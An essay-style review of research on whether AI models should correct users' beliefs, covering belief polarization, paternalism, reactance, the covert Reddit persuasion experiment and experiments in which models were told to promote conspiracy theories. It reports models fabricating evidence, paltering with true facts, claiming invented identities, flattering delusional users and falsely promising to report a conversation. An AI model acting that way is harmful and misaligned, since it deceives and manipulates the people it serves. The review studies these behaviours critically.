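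People who see evidence on both sides can even become more confident without making an error. Psychologists have often treated it as irrational when two people with opposing beliefs see the same evidence and both grow surer. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that whether it is irrational depends on what else they believe. In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so they reasonably reach opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

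Jern and colleagues apply the idea to the experiment in which people read two conflicting studies of the death penalty and became more convinced of their existing views. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that if the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of finding the truth. If they are wrong, their prejudices will interfere and each study will be equally likely to reach either conclusion. Two contradictory studies are then a sign that the experts are wrong. Since she thinks the experts doubt the deterrent effect, her confidence in it should rise from 80% to about 88% on these numbers. Someone with the opposite beliefs on both questions should move just as far the other way.

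This doesn't show that the participants reasoned like that, and Jern and colleagues don't claim it does. In their own experiment, 417 people had to diagnose a patient from two conflicting test results. The researchers controlled the background information, so they knew when a perfect reasoner would become more certain. In that condition, 43% of the people who had to choose which test to believe became more certain, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who did not have to choose, the most common response was to become less certain. The researchers call these results "qualified support" for their account.

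*Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 314 people and again found that more of them grew certain when they should (45%, compared with 31% in the control group). On average, though, people polarized less than a perfect reasoner would have. Their answers best fitted a model in which people keep only two possibilities in mind at a time. In a second study, with 1,206 people, a financial reason to prefer one answer made no clear difference to how they used the evidence. Some users who hardly respond to an argument may therefore have too much to keep track of, in which case a shorter explanation would help more than a more forceful one.

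A long record of a user's opinions could help separate bias from reasonable distrust. Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* describes the standard theory, on which your present opinion should match your best estimate of your future rational opinion. If you expect to be surer next week, you should be surer now. A user who can foresee that anything she reads about the restaurant, good or bad, will make her keener on it breaks this rule, even if she has background beliefs like Alice's. But the assistant can't conclude that she breaks it just from being able to predict her opinions, because it may know of evidence she hasn't seen. Dorst also thinks the rule is wrong and that predictable polarization can be rational.

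### Compensating for a bias that may not exist

The diagnosis matters more if the assistant acts on it. Suppose the user by the river accepts that the reports are 90% reliable, but gives contrary evidence half its proper weight on a logarithmic scale. She then treats evidence of 9 to 1 as only 3 to 1, its square root, and ends up 57% confident instead of 31%.

The assistant could offset this by making the evidence look like 81 to 1, for instance by citing a newspaper article that only repeats the report as though it were a second, independent finding. A user who halves the weight of the evidence would treat this as 9 to 1 and arrive at 31%, the correct figure. But a user with no bias would fall to about 5%.

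| How she weighs contrary evidence | Belief after 9-to-1 evidence | Belief after 81-to-1 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At full weight | 31% | 5% |
| At half weight | 57% | 31% |

The assistant cannot tell from one answer which kind of user it has. Someone who thinks the reports are right 75% of the time and weighs them properly also ends at 57%. If the reports really are that reliable, her estimate is already correct, and the fake second finding would wrongly push it down to 31%.

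How confident the assistant would need to be that a bias is real before compensating for it depends on how we measure the harm. In percentage points, compensating for an imaginary bias does about as much harm as leaving a real one alone (26 points either way), so the assistant would need to be right more than half the time. In odds, compensating for an imaginary bias leaves the user wrong by a factor of nine, while leaving a real one alone leaves them wrong by a factor of three. The first error is twice as large on a logarithmic scale, so the assistant would need to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Neither calculation counts the wrong of deceiving the user, which the assistant would be doing even if every sentence it wrote was true.

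An assistant that presents evidence at its actual strength avoids this danger but leaves some biased users at 57%. If a second independent report really exists, the assistant should mention it to everyone, and then 5% is the right answer.

The user may also be compensating for her bias already. If she knows that she gets carried away by friends' ideas, she may have halved her planned investment before opening the chat. An assistant that corrects for her enthusiasm would then be repeating a correction she has already made.

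Persuading the user also wouldn't show that the assistant's diagnosis was right. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they like the products. An assistant that talked the woman out of the restaurant could similarly treat her decision as proof of what she had wanted. They add that a robot trying to serve an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person, because their model doesn't include self-determination and so doesn't treat losing it as a harm.

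### Whether the errors are errors

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that many of the standard biases are errors. Cowen and Dold (2021) summarize Rizzo and Whitman's book *Escaping Paternalism* in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium. Economists often call people rational only if their preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Rizzo and Whitman see no reason to believe that consistency generally makes people better off. They propose "inclusive rationality", which covers any purposeful action by people with limited knowledge and mental capacity. Even a biased belief can be worth having if it motivates or comforts someone. The woman's optimism about the restaurant, for example, might get her there at five in the morning to help with the bread.

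In *Inclusive Rationality and Paternalism*, Whitman and Rizzo (2021) argue that researchers focus on people's choices because they are easy to observe, even though whether a choice is a mistake depends on the person's reasons, which are harder to observe. If a user says she wants to save more and then books an expensive holiday, the conflict doesn't show whether the mistake is the goal or the holiday. Whitman and Rizzo complain that paternalists usually side with whichever preference society approves of. An assistant would probably call the holiday a lapse, but the user may have said she wanted to save only because she felt she ought to.

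*Escaping Paternalism Book Club*, an online discussion of Whitman and Rizzo's book, quotes the question "If actions do not reveal preferences, then what does?" Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that actions reveal preferences only if we already assume that people act rationally, so actions cannot prove that a choice served someone's goals or defeated them. Whitman and Rizzo accept something close to this when they call themselves "agnostics" about people's irrationality.

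Rizzo and Whitman also argue that outsiders know too little to intervene well, because policymakers rarely know how strong a person's biases are, what the person already does to manage them, or whether two of them cancel out. In the online discussion, they reply to critics that people budget, diet and join support groups, and show less bias when it would harm them more. The woman may be both too hopeful about her friend's plans and too afraid of losing money, and so invest about the right amount. An assistant that corrected only her fear could lead her to invest too much and lose a great deal of money.

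Defenders of behavioural economics reply that this leaves too little room for mistakes. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, a contributor to the symposium, objects that inclusive rationality implies that whatever people do must be best for them. He argues that many ordinary ideas of a bad decision depend on some requirement of consistency. Sunstein's car buyer, who turns down the fuel-saving model for no stated reason, is a good test case. If she changes her mind as soon as someone shows her the figures, it is hard to attribute her first choice to a hidden value, and the simplest explanation is that she had made a mistake by her own standards.

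Grüne-Yanoff suggests finding out how people themselves see their options. Whitman and Rizzo reply that interviews are expensive and that people may not tell the truth. Expense is much less of a problem when an assistant is already talking to its user, but the user may still give the answer she thinks sounds best.

Both sides could accept an assistant that points out conflicts between a user's aims. Whitman and Rizzo are drawn to the idea that irrationality, where it exists, may consist in having impulses that one never weighs against each other. If the woman wrote in March that her savings were for a deposit on a house, the assistant could remind her and ask whether her plan has changed, without having to decide which plan was the bias.

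### Errors in the assistant's own judgement

The assistant may have biases of its own. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models that are now fairly old (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B). In 30% to 66% of comparisons between two items, the models' choice depended on the order of the items. On survey-style questions, they picked the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. Triggers for biases such as anchoring and sunk costs shifted their answers by about 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale.

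Prompts meant to reduce bias made the models much less sensitive to the order of options, but accuracy fell by 4.4% on the questions about anchoring, sunk costs and similar biases. Newer models may do better, but a developer would have to test this, because telling a model to be unbiased evidently doesn't guarantee that it will be. A model that gives undue weight to whatever comes first could, for example, judge a user mainly by her earliest chats.

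A label can also be hard to correct. Once the user model records that a user dismisses contrary evidence, the assistant can treat any disagreement from her as another instance of it without checking whether she is right, an error known as Bulverism. To guard against this, the developer could require each entry to include what behaviour would count against it, and let the user see and dispute the entry.

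The assistant may be wrong about the facts, as Gemini was when it denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered. And some conspiracies are real, as MK Ultra was.

Official denials are weak evidence against a claim that officials are lying, because officials would deny it whether or not it was true. Gelpí and colleagues give the example of a study that supports vaccines, which fits both the view that vaccines are safe and scientists are honest and the view that vaccines are unsafe and scientists manipulate their data. People can use the same reasoning to dismiss any evidence against any theory, so an assistant cannot just accept it. The assistant can look for evidence that the supposed conspirators do not control.

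Suppose a user had told an assistant in 2012 that Volkswagen was cheating on emissions tests. All the official test results would have contradicted her, and the assistant might well have recorded that she was prone to believing conspiracy theories. But she would have been right, and Volkswagen admitted the cheating in 2015. Engineers at West Virginia University helped expose it by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, where the software that fooled the laboratory tests did not hide the emissions.

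## How unrequested correction affects users' resistance, trust and skill

Everyone in the debunking experiments had agreed to a conversation, so the results don't show how people react to a correction they didn't ask for. If a father is writing a letter to his child's school and his assistant adds a paragraph defending the measles vaccine, he may reconsider his view, but he may also trust the assistant less next time. Far fewer experiments have tested unrequested corrections than corrections given to willing listeners.

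### Reactance

The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who feel someone is threatening their freedom to choose want to reassert it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they are told. He called this reactance. Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, found reactance in four studies of consumer choice. When experts or software gave unsolicited advice that contradicted people's first impressions of the options, people deliberately went against the advice.

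If the same thing happened in the restaurant case, an argument against the investment could make the woman keener to invest. But she could lose her savings by being contrary, and a shopper in an experiment risks much less. The studies are also about recommendations, which tell people what to choose. Pointing out that her business case omits costs doesn't tell her what to choose, so it gives her less to rebel against.

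*Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking* (Mosleh, Martel and colleagues, 2021) tested correction on people who had not agreed to it. Using accounts that looked human, the researchers replied publicly to 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news, with a link to a fact-check. Over the next day, the corrections led these users to retweet content from less reliable sources, with a more partisan slant and more toxic language. The changes were small, around 1% for the reliability of the sources, and the users' own posts did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that a public correction draws people's attention away from accuracy, perhaps because they start thinking about how they look to others.

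An assistant corrects its user in private, and a private message can improve what people share. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (2021) reports an experiment in which Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues sent unsolicited private messages to more than 5,000 Twitter users, asking each to judge whether one non-political headline was accurate. The users then shared news from somewhat more reliable sources. This result supports having an assistant ask questions rather than dispute conclusions. However, the message was private and also accused nobody of a mistake, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

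People may also resist software less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some thought they were talking to an AI and others thought they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance, so they saw little point in trying.

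Boissin and colleagues found no such difference for conspiracy beliefs, perhaps because facts settle more of an argument about conspiracies than one about exercise. A user who resists less because arguing seems pointless has not weighed the reasons any better, though defenders of correction could welcome the lower resistance. Lang's co-reasoning also works only if the user answers back.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

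*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) studied unrequested argument in 3,160 participants' ordinary use of a chatbot. For eight weeks, some participants used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was doing so. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and the rest used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

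The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument.

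Covert steering is the hardest kind of correction to defend, and here it had almost no effect on users' opinions. The result may depend on the subject, though. People might mention an economic policy only a few times in two months, and an argument hidden in an answer about something else has to be short. An assistant designed to counter a user's habit of ignoring contrary evidence would have a chance to do so in nearly every decision she discussed.

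The participants who received covert arguments didn't know about them, so they also couldn't resent them. The experiment therefore can't show how users react when an assistant openly disputes a belief they haven't asked it to assess. Philosophers disagree most about this practice, and nobody appears to have tested it over weeks of ordinary use.

### Who chooses to be corrected

Outside experiments, most people decline to talk to persuasive software. Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. Of those who did, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 people contacted. Tadepalli argues that persuasion is unusually easy in experiments because participants have volunteered their attention, and that their willingness to take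 part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

A personal assistant already has its user's attention but can easily lose it. For example, a father who asked for a letter will look for the letter and may skip an added paragraph about measles.

People do ask AI to check claims. On X, formerly Twitter, anyone can tag the platform's chatbot, Grok, under a post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than a million such requests to Grok and a rival chatbot over about eight months. The requests are often about someone else's post. For the person who wrote it, Grok's reply is unrequested and public, like the replies in the Twitter experiment.

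People who ask for a fact-check may also not use it well. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) had people judge political headlines. Some participants saw verdicts from an early version of ChatGPT, and others could choose whether to see them. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks by humans did. People became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines that it gave no clear verdict on.

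Participants who chose to see the verdicts were more likely to believe false headlines, but no more likely to believe true ones. They may have differed from other participants to begin with, and current models make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT did then. Still, the result suggests that consent isn't enough, since people who ask for help can also misread it.

### The Reddit experiment

The best-known case of AI arguing with people who had not agreed to it took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award it a "delta".

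Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies from accounts that appeared to belong to people. They describe the system in their own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). It assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply. For personalized replies, a language model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The system then produced 16 candidate replies, used another model to choose one through a knockout tournament, and posted it after around 15 minutes.

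| Kind of reply | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | The post and the author's inferred traits | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | The post only | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community style | The post, with training on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comparison | | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The inferred traits made almost no difference, which fits the weak results for profiles in most controlled experiments. The AI's lead over humans is less certain. The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but discarded more than half because they were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the success rates are too high. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or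 about 8%.

The replies also contained false claims about who had written them. Some accounts claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments. The AI claimed an identity of its own in 43%, referred to someone else's in 46%, and appealed to personal experience it could not have had in 65%. Jaidka and Ahmed also coded 44% of the comments as relying on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. These comments argued against people's opinions partly by exploiting a bias. An honest assistant could not use invented experiences, so the Reddit success rates are weak evidence of how persuasive it would be.

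The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, after finishing the experiment, and the moderators told users on 26 April. In a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-written comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so, that disclosing the AI would have made the study impossible, and that they had checked every comment for harmful content. They pointed out that people come to the forum to hear arguments against their views.

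The moderators accused the researchers of manipulating users and complained to the university. They also objected that the team had added personalization without further ethical review. In the instructions for inferring users' traits, reprinted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely told the model that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts and said it would send the university and the researchers formal legal demands.

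The university at first defended much of the project. Its ethics commission gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but described the risks as minimal and said that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. A spokesperson later told 404 Media that the committee had warned the researchers beforehand that the study was "exceptionally challenging" and had advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The university promised stricter reviews and an internal investigation, and said the researchers had decided not to publish.

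According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university also said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that none of its researchers or students were involved while it ran. The researchers, who remained anonymous, eventually issued a "full and deeply felt apology".

The experiment is an awkward precedent for both sides of the debate about unsolicited correction. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, but they had not agreed to let software write them, make false claims about itself, or search their old posts for personal traits. Likewise, a user who tells her assistant to challenge her has not agreed to every method it might use.

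People also didn't resist at the time. The researchers say that nobody on the forum suspected AI, and many users awarded deltas. Users became angry at the researchers after the disclosure. An assistant that secretly uses its records to correct people might look successful for months and then lose their trust all at once. Secret correction can also harm other people. Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab at Cornell University, asked in a post quoted by Retraction Watch whether people on the forum would still believe they were talking to humans. If they don't, the forum may become worse at changing anyone's mind.

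### Trust after a disagreement

Even open correction may make an assistant less popular. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a theory they were unsure about with an AI, which argued for the theory in some conversations and against it in others. Participants who heard the AI argue for the theory found the AI more informative and collaborative than those who heard it argue against the theory, and they reported more trust in AI afterwards. This suggests that people can't be relied on to reward an assistant for accuracy, though it doesn't show that correction lowered anyone's trust, which may have risen in both groups by different amounts.

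A loss of trust could make later corrections less effective, since the debunking conversations worked somewhat less well on people who trusted AI less. That comparison was between different people, so the pattern may not hold for one person whose trust declines. If it does, one resented correction would do little damage, but many might. Disclosing an assistant's intent to persuade could also make it less persuasive, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that such disclosure reduced persuasion.

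The effects of unrequested correction may depend heavily on how the assistant responds when its user objects. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 14 language models questions on subjects such as health, law and history, then challenged their answers with stock phrases like "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, dropped it in about 15%, and softened it in most of the rest. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by apologizing or praising the objection. In more than half of the replies with an explicit apology, the model kept its claim unchanged.

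The challenges contained no new evidence, so a model with a correct answer was right to keep it. But apologizing while changing nothing could easily sound insincere, especially to a user who never wanted the correction. GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of cases, while a small, older DeepSeek model did so in 40%. An assistant like the DeepSeek model would correct users without being asked, then often back down as soon as they seemed annoyed. Since the users were simulated, the study can't show which response real people prefer.

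### Unaided judgement

Someone could resent a correction and still learn from it. If correction taught people to judge better by themselves, it would resemble a boost, and critics such as McCord would have less reason to fear that people will lose the habit of thinking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* tested this with 67 people who judged whether news headlines and their images were real or fake. Three sessions, two weeks apart, followed the same steps:

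1. Participants judged four items alone.
2. They discussed those items with GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again.
3. They judged new items without help.

Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when they had the AI's help. When they began with a wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But accuracy on new items, measured right after each AI session, fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last. Nearly all of the decline came from participants increasingly failing to recognize fake items.

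We can't yet conclude that the AI made people worse at this, because no group did the same tasks without AI. Boredom or fatigue could explain some of the decline, and the researchers mention fatigue as a possible cause. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the AI that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It was 6.8 points lower after four weeks, but the confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. The study most clearly shows that three sessions of correct, detailed explanations produced no detectable improvement.

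The AI's manner may have affected how accurate participants were before they received help. Those whose conversations contained more guiding questions tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.46), while those who got the answer at the start tended to be less accurate (−0.31). Lara and Deckers would expect this from a Socratic assistant. However, the AI argued only with participants who were wrong, so people who already judged well may have had different conversations for that reason. The researchers examined 21 kinds of conversational move, so some correlations could be due to chance.

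The students in Bishop and colleagues' critical thinking class gained lasting skill, but they had to apply the rules themselves. An assistant that always supplies the missing evidence applies the rules for its user. This is a reason to ask the woman what her friend will pay in rent instead of telling her that rent is missing, at least if she wants to get better at planning. If she only wants this one business case, telling her is quicker and may help her just as much.

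### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments last weeks at most, while people may use an assistant for years. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, using a tool that let them analyse the conversations without reading each one. They define an interaction as disempowering if it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values.

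The most common kind of severe case, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked Claude for the exact wording of romantic messages dozens of times in a single conversation and apparently sent them as written. In other conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or declared that someone the user knew was toxic or narcissistic. A few users later regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

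These findings partly support correction, because in many of the worst conversations the assistant agreed with its user or did whatever she asked. An assistant that had questioned the stories of persecution might have prevented some harm, but users may not have welcomed it. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favorably than average. Such conversations also became a larger share of rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed.

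But Sharma and colleagues also warn that an AI can disempower people by replacing their value judgements with its own, even with good intentions. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant that corrects this person's mistaken belief that the land is only scrub helps them act on their values, but one that pressures them to rank jobs above wildlife, or wildlife above jobs, interferes with those values. On this view, the assistant may tell the woman that her business case omits costs, but not that a good return matters more than helping a friend.

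The study can't show how often an assistant should intervene. It rated the potential for harm in single conversations, usually without evidence of what people did afterwards. It also didn't compare users an assistant had corrected with users it had left alone.

### When it is reasonable to defer

Relying on an assistant is not always a failure. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars loses a skill but still controls where she goes. They think deference is a problem only if it leads to false beliefs, borrowed values or actions that don't fit the person's own values. If the assistant is usually right, deferring to its corrections may even be the most reasonable response.

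*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines the strongest version of this idea, AI preemptionism, which holds that when an AI is reliably better than its user on some subject, its answer should replace the user's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The argument rests on track records. Suppose an assistant is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, its user is right about 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34% of questions (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), and the assistant will be right in 27 of every 34 disagreements. If the user always defers, she will be right 90% of the time. If she overrules the assistant in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right 80% of the time. Overruling it helps only if she can pick out the disagreements in which she is probably right.

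Lange rejects preemptionism because an AI may not know what the user knows, and its general success can make people assume that it has already considered everything. A person who has dropped her own reasons also has nothing left with which to notice a mistake. He proposes that she treat the AI's answer as one strong reason among others. By default she should defer to a reliable system, but she should hold back or reconsider in any of these circumstances:

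- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A human expert or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system may not have considered.

The woman with the restaurant plan could cite at least two of these. Her assistant has no track record of predicting whether a particular friend's restaurant will succeed, and she may have watched that friend run a kitchen for ten years. She should take the missing costs seriously, because anyone can check that they are missing, but she has little reason to defer to the assistant on whether to invest.

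The assistant may also lack authority when she hasn't asked for advice. On the definition Lange uses, an authority is someone you rightly believe to be able and willing to help you reach your own goals in some area of knowledge. If she wanted help with a document, the assistant may know more than she does about failed restaurants without being an authority for her on whether to open one. To become one, it would have to show her something she wanted to know.

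Ahlstrom-Vij would distrust the last item on Lange's list, since people overestimate how often they know better than a good rule. Lange could guard against this by telling the assistant her reason and seeing whether its answer changes. But some models back down when a user just says they are wrong, so a changed answer is useful only if the assistant can explain what her reason changed.

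## Who directs the assistant, and how the same ability can flatter or mislead

Arguments for correcting users, and for deferring to a reliable AI, assume that the AI is trying to get the answer right, which depends partly on who instructs it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues tested what happens when an AI is instructed to mislead.

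### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

In the four experiments, 3,996 participants each named a conspiracy theory and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

The first experiment, with 1,092 participants, used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, and the instructions let it invent evidence. Average belief in the theory started at 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against it, though the difference between the sizes of these effects could be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 814 people, the standard GPT-4o had similar effects (up 11.9 points, down 12.9). It tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations when instructed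 to, so OpenAI's safeguards had hardly any effect.

One participant in the second experiment was 49% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and gave fabricated evidence. By the end of the conversation, the participant was 99% sure and wanted to "stand up to people in power".

The truth had one advantage that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Promotion mostly persuaded people that the theory might be partly true, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it.

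People could not easily tell which kind of AI they had talked to. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting AI 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, and the debunking AI 5.1. They also found the promoting AI's arguments stronger and rated the two as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, slightly more after the misleading one. Participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the promoting AI was partly agreeing with them.

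The paper also reports a conflicting result. Across all four experiments, people rated the debunking AI 0.23 standard deviations higher in conversations where the model did as instructed. The researchers do not explain the conflict, so it is unclear whether people generally prefer to be misled. But a company could not rely on users' ratings to reveal that its assistant was spreading falsehoods.

### What an instruction to be accurate changes

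In the third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o that it must "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The instruction removed about two-thirds of its power to promote conspiracy theories and little of its power to debunk them:

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for, in points | Fall when arguing against, in points | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
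|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o instructed to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. The researchers read 60 of these and found that it had often started by setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. In the others, the model did argue for the theory, but its effect was only 64% of the standard model's.

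The researchers did not preregister this experiment, and an AI system checked the claims. Still, the finding is good news for developers, because the instruction is free to add and an honest debiasing assistant would lose very little by following it.

Instructing an assistant to be accurate does not stop it from misleading people with true statements, a practice called paltering. Even without the instruction, most of what the models told people in favour of the conspiracy theories was accurate. In the most accurate quarter of conversations, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. For example, a model can truthfully mention that the CIA once ran secret mind-control experiments and that phones contain microphones, leaving the listener to draw a conclusion that neither fact supports.

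This is close to what Breakey calls rational manipulation, and a fact-checker who looked at one sentence at a time would miss it. Catching it would require checking the whole argument, for instance by asking whether the listener would think differently if she knew what the model had left out.

### How GPT-5.2 differed

The fourth experiment, with 1,272 people, compared four of the most advanced models then available. All had their normal safeguards, and the instructions again permitted them to invent evidence.

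| Model | Change in belief when told to promote the theory, in points | Conversations in which it tried to | False claims when told to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 3.6% |

When told to promote the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in 15.6%. As a result, people who talked to GPT-5.2 believed their theory less on average afterward, whichever instruction the researchers had given the model. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, had complied almost every time, so the change presumably came from how OpenAI trained the newer model.

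These percentages may not apply to the newer models released since. The experiment shows that a capable model can resist an instruction to mislead, and that developers had not made such resistance standard. It also shows that a developer's training can override the wishes of whoever deploys the model. Few people will object when the subject is chemtrails, but the same training could stop a model from defending an unpopular claim that is true.

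### Correcting the damage

After the conversations promoting a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably misled them. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before participants had spoken to any AI. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level. The participant who had become 99% sure about chemtrails ended up 10% sure.

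These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes, the corrector had the transcript, and participants had just learned that they had been deceived. Someone whose own assistant has misled her for months would normally have none of these advantages. The experiments also do not show how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers could not ethically leave people uncorrected.

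People also took up false beliefs more readily than they spread them. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promotion by Claude and Grok raised the share who would post in favour by about 9 points each, increases that could be due to chance. People may worry about their reputations when they post, which would protect their followers more than themselves. A father who has come to distrust a vaccine can still refuse it without telling anyone.

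People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were somewhat harder to persuade. A trusted assistant would therefore be better able to correct its user, but also to deceive her.

### Whether the alternative is flattery

Users are more likely to have an assistant that agrees with them too much than one instructed to promote conspiracy theories, which few will have. Defenders of correction can therefore answer the charge of interference by arguing that if an assistant would flatter its user by default, it is already influencing her, and arguing back only offsets that influence.

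An assistant's agreement can go as far as encouraging a user's delusions. In May 2025 ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* and found that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions for nearly a month. When Brooks realized what had happened and asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it falsely promised to do so. Adler also found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

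One case cannot show how common this is. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional users' beliefs, including dangerous ones. But this will be more common in the chats of people known to have had delusions than in ordinary use. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations and found severe distortion of reality in fewer than one in a thousand.

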